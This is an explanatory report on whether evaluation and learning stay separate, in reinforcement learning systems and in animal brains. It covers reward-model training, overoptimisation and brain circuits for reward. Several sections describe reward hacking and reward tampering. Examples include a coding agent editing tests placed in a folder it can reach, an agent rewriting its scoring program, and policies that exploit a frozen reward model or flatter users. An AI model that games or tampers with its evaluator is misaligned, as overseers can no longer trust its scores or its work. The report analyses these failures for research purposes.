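# Whether reward and policy have stayed separate in machine learning practice

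## Reward, policy and five ways in which they can be separate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers have used it to train game players, robot controllers and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The usual diagram has two parts, one that scores behaviour and one that learns from the scores. The brain mixes evaluation with learning, and people disagree about whether every capable learner has to. Machine learning systems offer some evidence, because their designers can choose to keep the two parts separate. Whether designers have done so depends a good deal on what "separate" means.

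### A game with a score

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small game in which an agent, the part that learns and decides, moves around a grid of squares containing rocks and diamonds. The agent pushes an object by walking into it from an adjacent square. At every time step, a program counts the diamonds in a marked goal area, subtracts the number of rocks there, and sends the agent the result.

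The layout of the board is the state. A step in some direction is an action. The number that comes back is the reward, the score that training tries to raise. The policy is the part of the system that chooses actions and that training changes; in symbols it is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training aims at the total over a whole game, and not just at the next reward:

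$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the policy and the game.

Most pushes don't immediately change the score, so an agent would have little to learn from immediate reward alone. Many agents therefore also learn a value estimate, or critic, a prediction of future reward from a given state. Suppose, to simplify, that the game gives a reward of 1 when a diamond reaches the goal area and then ends, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent stands behind a diamond one push from the goal, the correct value is 1. Two pushes away it is 0.9, and three pushes away it is 0.81, although the next push from there earns a reward of 0.

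The agent can learn these numbers by nudging each estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

If the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, the one-push estimate has settled at 1 and the two-push estimate starts at 0.5, then one push moves the two-push estimate to 0.54. Part of the target is the agent's own prediction. Only $r$ comes from outside the agent's predictions, and if $r$ were always 0, the estimates would shrink to 0.

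Further rewards will correct a wrong value estimate, but nothing in the training loop corrects a wrong reward. If the programmer swapped the signs of the rewards for rocks and diamonds, the agent would learn to collect rocks. The critic, which makes the value estimates, is part of the learner, and so is the policy. The two can share machinery without making the reward any less separate from the policy.

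### Where the reward comes from

The field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, places the reward outside the agent. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, and also its reward, even when a circuit in the robot's own body computes it. Sutton and Barto argue that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its rewards arise and still face a hard problem, just as a person can fully understand a Rubik's cube and still fail to solve it.

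They also advise rewarding a chess program for winning, but not for taking pieces or holding the centre, since it might otherwise find a way to take pieces while losing the game. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and it can happen even when the boundary is fully intact.

The rule stipulates how to set up a problem, so it cannot establish what real machines are like. Sutton and Barto also let the boundary between agent and environment vary with the purpose; in a complicated robot, one agent's decisions can be part of another agent's environment. A diagram can therefore easily make a system look more neatly divided than it is. For example, someone could label the grading part of a self-grading program "environment", even though every training step also changes that part.

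The usual picture has to be adjusted for animals, because the outside world does not give them a numerical reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, divide the environment into an external and an internal one and place the source of reward in the internal one, which is inside the organism but outside the part that learns. (They call this source a "critic", a word more often used for the value estimate.) On their account, the reward is a product of evolution, and the animal learns values and behaviour from it during its life.

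They tested the idea in simulation. In one experiment an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, a stand-in for reproductive success, rose by one at each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not itself raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The experimenters searched through 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The simplest choice, rewarding the agent only for increases in fitness, did very poorly. Every function that beat the best reward based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. The best function used a small thirst penalty of 0.04, while rewards that favoured drinking too strongly kept the agent from eating often enough. In another experiment food was absent for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions favoured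 opening boxes, so the agent already knew how to open them when they began to hold food.

The agents in these runs could not change their rewards, but the search had picked rewards to suit that particular kind of learner. A reward can therefore be outside the learner's control and still fit the learner closely. The experiments show that a fixed reward of this kind can produce behaviour that looks like curiosity or foresight. They do not establish that animals work this way, since Singh and colleagues built the separation into the simulation.

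### Language models as policies

A language model is a policy in which the state is the prompt and the action is the completion, the text that the model writes in reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which each episode consists of one prompt and one completion, and the completion receives a single reward.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, measures how much one probability distribution, $P$, differs from another, $Q$. Here $P$ is the trained policy and $Q$ is usually the model from which training started. Trainers often subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) gives the common form, in which training maximises the average of the reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the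 divergence, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, so one term of the objective is never fully external to the policy. But the penalty only limits how far the policy moves and does not measure how good an answer is, so the tests that follow concern $r$.

### Five tests of separation

In this report, the evaluator is whatever produces the score, which may be a person, a program, a separate model or the policy itself. An evaluator can be separate from a policy in one respect but not in another.

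The first way reward and policy can be separate is that the score comes from outside the policy. This requires an external anchor, which is a source of evaluation that is not computed from the policy's current state, such as a human label, a test suite or a game score. A model that answers arithmetic questions meets this condition if a calculator marks its answers. It does not if the model answers each question twenty times and a script rewards every answer that agrees with the majority, because the script does not check against the correct answer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a reward of 1 for a response equivalent to a known correct answer, and 0 otherwise, from rewards built from the model's own output distribution, on the hypothesis that confidence goes with quality. The motive for using the second kind is that external anchors can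 be scarce. For example, tests for code in large repositories may be missing or unreliable.

Reward and policy can be separate in the sense that the evaluator and the policy use different weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A translation model meets this condition if a second network grades its drafts, but not if it grades them itself, even by comparing each draft with a translation that a person wrote. The person's translation comes from outside the model, but the grading still uses the policy's weights. *LaSeR* (2025) contrasts separately trained verifiers with recent attempts to make one policy model both write solutions and verify them, and cites five such studies, all from 2025.

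Reward and policy fail the test of shared origin if their networks started as the same pretrained model (one that has already learned from a large body of text), even if their weights now differ. An essay writer fails if its grader is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and passes if the grader was built from a different company's model. Two descendants of one model could share weaknesses, so the grader might miss the same errors that the writer tends to make. Passing is a matter of degree, since different companies may train on much the same web text. Failing is quite common. Lambert recounts that in the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, the reward network and the policy both started from the same instruction-tuned model.

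The next test, coupled updating, concerns when the reward and the policy are trained. Suppose a model writes jokes, and a grader trained on audience ratings scores them. The system passes if the engineers train the grader once and then leave it alone. It fails if they retrain the grader every night on ratings of the newest jokes, because the policy's output then affects how the policy will be graded the next day. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, note that learning a reward and optimising it are typically different processes at different stages, and they analyse an agent that does both at once over a single continuous life. Coupling can also help, since a grader that never sees new jokes may become a poor judge of them.

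Reach, finally, is whether the policy's actions can alter the evaluator or what the evaluator sees, beyond the work submitted for grading. A coding agent passes this test if the tests that score its program run on a machine it cannot access, but fails if they sit in a folder it can edit. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, or with the feedback used to train it, from tampering with its inputs. They separate both from gaming a reward that remains intact. If the diamond game gave a reward for each arrival in the goal area, pushing one diamond in and out forever would be gaming, while rewriting the counting program would be tampering. According to their causal analysis, the agent has nothing to gain by tampering if no chain of cause and effect runs from its actions through the evaluator to the reward. If there is such a chain, tampering may or may not increase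 the reward. These chains can be hard to spot. For example, a bug in some versions of a *Super Mario* game lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves, which in principle makes it possible to change the score directly.

Here is how the failing systems fare on all five tests, with the original diamond game added for comparison. "Pass" means separate.

| Invented system | Source | Shared weights | Shared origin | Coupled updating | Reach |
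|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond game, counting program on a sealed machine | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Arithmetic model paid for agreeing with its own majority | **fail** | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Translator that checks its drafts against a human translation | pass | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
| Essay writer graded by a frozen copy of its starting model | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
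| Joke writer with another company's model as grader, retrained nightly | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Coding agent with its tests in an editable folder | pass | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |

The translator fails three tests because of one design choice. Its evaluator shares the policy's weights, so it also shares the policy's source and changes whenever the policy does. Counting failed tests can therefore be misleading, and so can taking a pass at face value. The essay writer passes the source test only because its grader has stopped changing, and the grader's verdicts draw only on what was already in the writer's starting model. The arithmetic script never changes either, but the majority it counts shifts with every update to the policy.

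### The question for built systems

For most of the field's history, the evaluator was a few lines of code. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) still described the reward as most often coming from a function that a person has explicitly programmed. Such a function is separate from the policy in every way except perhaps reach, which depends on where the code runs. Training on human preferences replaced it with a learned network, and the studies of self-verification and of confidence as a reward go further in the same direction. Two of the recipes that Lambert treats as canonical moved the other way. Tülu 3, an openly documented language model, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, added or enlarged a stage in which the reward comes from checking answers.

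Have actual systems passed fewer of these tests over time, and if so, which ones have they stopped passing? The answer may differ between published methods and systems in wide use. What a failure would mean also depends on the test. Engineers might merge the evaluator and the policy into one network just because it costs less to run than two, which would reveal little about what a capable learner needs. Failures on the source test would reveal more, provided that the systems kept improving without an external anchor.

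## How the brain mixes evaluation with learning, and two explanations of it

Singh and colleagues place the source of an animal's reward inside its body but outside the part that learns. Neuroscientists disagree about whether real brains are divided this way. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, has proposed in detail where the division lies. His proposal makes it easier to weigh the evidence that brains mix evaluation with learning, because it already includes much of what looks like mixing.

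### Learning and steering

In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (first published in 2022, revised in 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum (a deeper structure involved in choosing actions), the cerebellum, the hippocampus and the amygdala. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem.

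The two subsystems differ in whether they learn from scratch. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes says a region learns from scratch if its output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning during the animal's life, like the output of a neural network that starts with random weights. The genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning. The steering subsystem, by contrast, works from birth. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a sign of a diving bird, and this circuit connects directly to another that makes the mouse run.

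The steering subsystem also sends reward signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes uses these signals to explain why people and squirrels learn such different things with similar cortical machinery. In his deliberately simplified example, a human brainstem rewards high social status, while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts in the autumn.

Researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a likely supporter and evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides as likely opponents, since they think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. The question is hard to settle because newborns are difficult to study, and even a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

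### How a fixed circuit can respond to a learned idea

An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. Byrnes attributes this feeling largely to the steering subsystem, but nothing in the hypothalamus or brainstem represents "colleague" or "scientist".

The genome can't specify a connection from the neurons that represent "scientist" to the circuit for shame, because it is fixed before the cortex learns patterns from an animal's experience. Different groups of neurons may come to represent "scientist" in different people, and no group will in someone who has never heard of science. According to Byrnes, this is also why the steering subsystem has its own senses. For example, the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, can detect a few fixed patterns without help from the visual cortex.

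Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors that he calls thought assessors, most of them in the striatum and neighbouring areas. Each assessor predicts one signal in the steering subsystem, such as the one for crying or goosebumps. At first it receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem, most of them irrelevant. When the steering signal arrives, the connections that helped predict it grow stronger and the others weaken. After enough experience, thinking of an event can trigger the prediction before the event occurs.

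The assessor sends its output back to the steering subsystem. Because this output always predicts the same thing, the genome can fix its meaning in advance. An assessor for crying might learn to respond to thoughts of shivering kittens, but the circuit that receives its output doesn't need to represent kittens, since it receives only a number for how likely crying is. Byrnes suggests there are hundreds or thousands of such assessors.

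One assessor predicts how good or bad a thought is overall, which is roughly a value estimate. For example, a man who is cold decides to fetch a sweater from upstairs. He gets no warmer as he climbs the stairs, so his hardwired circuits receive no evidence that the plan is good. In Byrnes's model, the circuits then send the assessor's own prediction back as though it were the true value, and the man keeps walking. When he puts the sweater on, signals of warmth override the prediction and correct it if it was wrong.

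So Byrnes's account already contains a learned evaluator, which drives behaviour unaided much of the time. Only the primary reward, which the hardwired circuits compute, is supposed to be separate from learning. Even that separation is partial, because the circuits apply a fixed rule to inputs that include the assessors' learned predictions. For example, someone alone in bed can laugh at a remembered joke and enjoy laughing, although nothing in the room is funny.

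### Dopamine and the songs of finches

Many neuroscientists regard dopamine, a chemical messenger, as the brain's main teaching signal for reinforcement. In recordings that became famous in the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave monkeys drops of juice after a cue such as a light. At first, dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the cue meant, the neurons fired at the cue instead, and if no juice followed, they fired less than usual.

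These responses resemble the bracketed term in the diamond game's learning rule, $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Suppose an animal predicts 0.9 and expects nothing afterward. The error is 0.1 if it receives 1 and −0.9 if it receives nothing. This signal combines the reward with the animal's own predictions, so a recording from a dopamine neuron doesn't isolate the reward. But an ordinary reinforcement learning program computes the same quantity, and its reward can come from a sealed machine. The dopamine result therefore shows that reward and prediction are mixed in the teaching signal, but it doesn't show where $r$ comes from.

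Songbirds are a harder case for a clean division. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor and then practises alone until he can reproduce it. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correctness is its own reward* that dopamine is critical to this learning, but that the bird's brain also has to learn the standard it uses to grade each attempt. Byrnes, by contrast, had imagined a bird whose brainstem could judge a good song from birth and which only had to learn how to sing one.

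Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, looked for where a songbird's brain evaluates its song. They studied AIV, a forebrain area that is comparable to mammalian cortex and connects to the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. Its neurons responded quickly to disruptive sounds while the bird was singing but not to the same kind of sound when it was silent, and birds with damage to the area learned their songs badly. Gong and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which experimenters used light to activate AIV's connections to the dopamine area whenever an adult bird sang a syllable at particular pitches. The birds came to avoid those pitches. In Byrnes's terms, a learned evaluator in the learning subsystem drove a reward signal in the steering subsystem.

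The dopamine response to errors is strong when a male practises alone, but according to the Asterisk essay, the same circuits suppress it when he sings to a potential mate. He then performs the song he has without correcting it. The essay treats the grading circuit as something like a thought assessor that innate circuits can switch on and off.

Gong and colleagues propose a mechanism for the learned standard. In their simulations, a network hears the tutor's song and learns to cancel it, so that a perfect match produces little activity and a mismatch produces a lot. The same circuit therefore stores the memory of the song and measures the error. Its error signal was good enough to train a simple reinforcement learning program to copy the sound patterns of real adult songs.

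Evaluation and learning are less merged here than they might seem, because the standard originally came from another bird, and in the simulations the network learned it before practice began. Similarly, engineers train the joke writer's grader once and then leave it alone. The finch's separation is incomplete, though, since the grading network also receives input from an area that helps to drive singing.

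### Hunger neurons and expectation

AgRP neurons are a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, which is part of the steering subsystem. Stimulating them makes an animal search for food and eat intensely, while silencing them can make it starve. According to *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers used to think the neurons mainly followed slow changes in hormones such as leptin and ghrelin, which reflect the body's energy stores.

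Newer recordings do not fit that account. AgRP neurons become more active over hours without food, but their activity falls within seconds when a hungry animal sees or smells something to eat, often before the first bite, according to *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*. Learned cues cause some of this drop. *Hedonics Act in Unison with the Homeostatic System* reviews evidence that the conditioned expectation of food controls the neurons from one second to the next, probably through inputs from the cortex and other regions. The neurons also affect learning. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues (2023) found that briefly inhibiting the neurons helped mice associate a particular place with food.

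These results show that the hypothalamus does more than signal the state of the body to the rest of the brain. They are still consistent with Byrnes's division, since he expects learned predictions to reach the hypothalamus through the assessors. Testing his division would require finding out whether the hypothalamic circuit itself stores what the animal has learned about the cue or only receives predictions learned elsewhere.

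Some steering circuits do change with experience. If a mouse keeps winning fights, a connection in its hypothalamus strengthens and the mouse becomes more aggressive. Repeated salt deprivation raises a rat's appetite for salt. Byrnes compares such changes to a counter in a computer program, which stores a number without learning anything complicated. The comparison is fair about the amount of learning, but the mouse would still fail the reach test for built systems, because its own behaviour alters a circuit that helps set its drives.

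### Learning from confidence

People can also learn from a signal that seems to have no external source. In *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016) trained 29 people to judge the tilt of a faint striped patch hidden in visual noise. Each patch was tilted 20 degrees one way or the other from a reference line, and the experimenters kept adjusting its contrast so that people were right about 80% of the time. Participants got no feedback on whether their answers were correct. They rated their confidence on each trial while a scanner measured their brain activity.

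They improved anyway. After training, they could judge fainter patches around the reference line they had practised with, but not around another line that they hadn't, and some of the advantage remained ten weeks later. Guggenmos and colleagues explained the improvement with a model in which confidence takes the place of reward. In outline, if $c$ is the confidence on this trial and $\bar{c}$ is a running average of earlier confidence, then

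$$\delta = c - \bar{c}, \qquad \Delta w_{ij} = \alpha\,\delta\,E_i A_j$$

where $E_i$ is the activity of a detector for one direction of tilt, $A_j$ is the activity of a unit that favours one answer, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between them and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. If someone who usually reports a confidence of 0.6 reports 0.8, $\delta$ is 0.2 and the connections behind that judgement get stronger. At 0.4 they get weaker.

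Activity in the ventral striatum and other areas rich in dopamine connections followed $\delta$ much as it follows errors in predicting money or juice. People whose brain activity followed $\delta$ more strongly also tended to learn more. This correlation across 29 people can't show that the confidence signal caused the improvement. A later paper, *The value of confidence*, extends the idea to learning which options are worth choosing.

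The rule's weakness is that nothing in it depends on the right answer, so a confident mistake strengthens the connections behind it just as a confident success does. It could work in this experiment because people's accuracy already rose steadily with their confidence, from close to guessing when they reported little. *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* notes that this kind of learning is still faster when people are told whether they were right. Some engineers now train language models on the models' own confidence, which relies on the same link between confidence and accuracy.

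Of this evidence, the confidence study comes closest to failing on source, because the system that is learning also produces the score. The study also tested a narrow skill, in adults who had been seeing tilted lines all their lives.

### Is the brain the kind of thing that has two parts?

Some neuroscientists object to the division itself. In *The Entangled Brain* (2022), Luiz Pessoa argues that perception, emotion, motivation and thought arise from large circuits spanning cortical and subcortical areas, rather than from separate regions, and that the same area can do different things depending on what it is connected to at the time. If he is right, it may make little sense to ask whether the hypothalamus evaluates or learns, because both functions would belong to the larger circuits it is part of. The results on AgRP neurons fit his view.

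Paul Cisek reaches a similar conclusion by tracing the brain's evolution. He starts with the simple feedback loops that early animals used to control their situation, for example by approaching food or escaping danger, and follows how these loops split and specialised. On his view, brain functions should be classified by this history rather than by categories borrowed from psychology. His work also counts against the "triune brain" theory, in which mammals added new layers on top of a reptile's brain, since the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three supposed layers.

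Byrnes accepts that last point and cites Cisek for it. He doesn't claim that the learning part is newer, and he thinks even fruit flies have both parts. He also warns against treating the two as rival agents, and compares them to interlocking gears. So his disagreement with Pessoa is narrower than it first appears. Both expect the hypothalamus and the cortex to exchange many signals, but they differ on whether one of them follows rules that the genome mostly fixed.

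The best evidence for a real difference between the learning and steering regions comes from counting cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review that has not been peer reviewed, compares the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of cell types, which differ in the genes they have switched on. The cortex and cerebellum have most of the neurons but comparatively few types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem have far more types for their size. Among learning regions, one with twice as many neurons as another has less than twice as many types, but among steering regions it has more than twice as many.

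Chen and Macosko argue that the division predicts this. A general learning algorithm can grow by copying the same parts, while each of the many innate drives and reflexes needs its own special circuit. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence, in time with breathing. They call the steering subsystem the organism's reward function.

The pattern supports the claim that the two parts were built differently, but it doesn't show that reward is independent of learning. A region with many innate cell types can still take learned inputs, and Chen and Macosko describe the two subsystems as tightly coupled. Their interpretation also isn't independent of Byrnes's, since they thank him for inspiring it.

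### The mixing as an accident

The kludge reading is that brains mix evaluation with learning because of their history, and that a designer starting from scratch could keep the two apart. A kludge is a clumsy arrangement that works. In *Kluge* (2008), the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that evolution can only modify what already exists and tends to keep whatever is good enough. One of his main examples is human memory. People find memories through cues and context, which is often unreliable, while a computer can look up an exact address.

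The neuroscientist David Linden makes a similar case in *The Accidental Mind*. As Byrnes reports it, one of Linden's central examples is that the brain has two systems for processing the senses, which looks like wasteful duplication. Byrnes replies that he would deliberately put two such systems into an artificial brain. One has to detect a few important things from birth and trigger fixed reactions, and the other has to learn patterns that no genome could encode in advance, like the smell of a particular tree.

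His reply is convincing about the senses but less relevant to reward, because duplicate senses keep the steering circuits separate from what the animal learns. Defending the mixing as good design requires explaining why learned predictions should feed back into the reward. Byrnes argues that they should because a genome can't know in advance where a concept will end up. An engineer, however, can stop the training, inspect the network and attach a new evaluator, though Byrnes doubts that this would be easy in a large system that never stops learning. If the difficulty comes from the limits of genomes, the mixing could be an excellent solution for animals and still be unnecessary for machines.

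### The mixing as a requirement

According to the functional-necessity reading, any sufficiently capable learner has to mix the two. Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A capable learner has to act well in situations that nobody could list in advance.
2. To score its behaviour there, the evaluator has to recognise what matters in those situations.
3. Recognising it takes concepts that the evaluator can only get by learning.
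4. The learner has the best available version of those concepts, and they change as it learns.
5. So the evaluator has to use the learner's concepts and change along with them.

The first two steps are plausible for open-ended tasks, but not for every task. Chen and Macosko's own example of a reward function comes from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and returns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Computing this reward requires no concept of a good position, however sophisticated the play becomes. The finch provides some support for the third step, because it can't grade its singing until it has learned a song to compare it with.

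Most of the dispute is about the step from 3 to 5. An evaluator could be learned and still be separate from the policy if it learned its concepts from different data and with different weights. Ruling this out would require showing that a second learner must fall behind the first, or that it costs too much to be practical. Whether it costs too much depends on budgets, which can change.

Few people have asserted the whole argument. The Asterisk essay comes close, saying that a brain-like artificial intelligence would need something like thought assessors to use learned concepts. But this claim covers only brain-like designs, and the essay also gives them a separate steering subsystem. Gong and colleagues write that agents must somehow construct an internal reward function for self-guided learning to be possible, but they are discussing learning without outside rewards. Pessoa's argument is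 about brains. Byrnes holds that a learner needs learned value estimates, but he expects the programmers of a brain-like system to have a "reward function slot" they can fill with whatever they want.

### What engineers should do if either reading is right

Suppose engineers can arrange the evaluator and policy however they like, and keep whatever works. If the brain's mixing of evaluation with learning is a kludge, they should be able to build highly capable systems whose reward comes from outside the policy and stays fixed while the policy trains. Some engineers will merge the two anyway for convenience, but separating them again should make the system more expensive, not less capable. A fixed external reward should also help wherever one is available.

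If the mixing is necessary, separate evaluators should work for games and arithmetic but start to fail as tasks become more open-ended. Engineers who began with a fixed evaluator would have to retrain it on the policy's latest output or build it from the policy's own network. The strongest support would come from systems that kept improving for a long time using only their own evaluations and overtook similar systems with an external anchor.

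The widespread use of critics would not support either reading, since Byrnes's account also includes a learned value estimate. Engineering practice is also not entirely independent evidence, because engineers have drawn on the brain. The Asterisk essay describes the program that the company DeepMind used to learn Atari games in 2013 as partly a digital echo of dopamine-based learning. If engineers copied a feature from the brain, its use doesn't show that they would have needed it anyway.

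## Reward models trained on human preferences

Nobody can write a short program that scores how helpful an answer is, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Engineers collect many such comparisons and train a network to predict them, and the network's output serves as the reward. These reward models make a good first test of the two readings of the brain because they handle tasks more open-ended than games, and the engineers who built the early ones kept them mostly separate from the policy.

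### From comparisons to a reward

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) dropped the assumption that the environment supplies a reward. Instead, a person compares two segments of an agent's behaviour, each a sequence of observations and actions, and picks the better one. A reward model learns from these choices, and the policy learns from the reward model.

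The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a language model, let $x$ be the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one. If the reward model gives them the scores $r(x,y_w)$ and $r(x,y_l)$, the predicted probability of the person's choice is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

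Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and equal scores give 0.5. Training minimises $-\log P$, averaged over all the comparisons. This loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The predictions depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change them.

The reward model and the policy in this early design had separate weights. But *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, points out that the reward could shift during a run because the engineers kept training the reward model while the policy trained. The design therefore fails the test of coupled updating.

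*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by people. To make a reward model, they removed the fine-tuned model's last layer, which turns the network's internal state into words, and trained the rest to output a single number. They then trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. At every token, or piece of a word, they subtracted a KL penalty from the reward for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

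| Network | Started from | Changes while the policy trains |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | fine-tuned model | yes |
| Reward model | fine-tuned model | no |
| Critic | reward model | yes |
| Reference for the KL penalty | fine-tuned model | no |

The reward model learns from human judgements. It has its own weights, which stay frozen while the policy trains, and the policy can't change them. Among learned evaluators, this is about as close as engineers have come to separating reward from policy completely, but the reward model and the policy still share an origin. More surprisingly, the critic, which predicts future reward, starts as a copy of the reward model.

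InstructGPT's policies and reward models were a little less closely related than the table suggests. All the reward models had 6 billion parameters (weights), partly because training was sometimes unstable at 175 billion. The largest policy had 175 billion, so it and its reward model can't have started as the same network, though both came from the GPT-3 family.

### What happens when a policy trains against a frozen reward model

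A reward model only approximates what people prefer, so a policy can hack it. Measuring this with human graders at every stage of training would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and defined its score as the true quality of an answer. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of the results to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

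They optimised with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. Best-of-$n$ changes which answers come out without changing any weights, and its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

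$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how steeply quality rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the curve bends back down. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2.5$. Beyond that point, selecting for higher proxy scores makes the answers worse. At $d = \alpha/\beta = 5$, the whole gain is gone.

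| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Answers sampled, $n$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

Nobody would sample 200 billion answers to one prompt. Reinforcement learning covers such distances much more easily, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Measured against KL divergence, its curve also rises and falls more slowly. (The formula for it probably fails very close to the starting point, where it has an infinite slope.)

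Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it at values up to 60,000, so at least that formula was used to predict results and not only to fit them. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and a higher peak. Reward models that had seen fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size made less difference than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same distance.

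The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't produce better answers at any given distance from the starting policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Wang, Tian and colleagues offer a reason in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (April 2026). KL divergence adds up every kind of change regardless of direction, so a policy can start flattering its users while barely increasing the total.

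### Why a frozen evaluator goes stale

Random error in the reward model can't explain these curves on its own. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and the quality and the noise have equal variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average. The policy would get half the improvement its score suggests, but true quality would keep rising with the score, whereas in the experiments it fell.

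Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to a change in the answers the reward model has to score. It was trained on comparisons of answers from an early version of the policy. If the longer answers in those comparisons were usually better, the reward model may learn to reward length, which works well until the policy starts producing answers far longer than any in the comparisons. No one has judged answers like these, so the reward model's errors on them have not been corrected, and optimisation favours the answers it scores too highly. The reward model therefore becomes worse at evaluating this policy, even though its weights have not changed.

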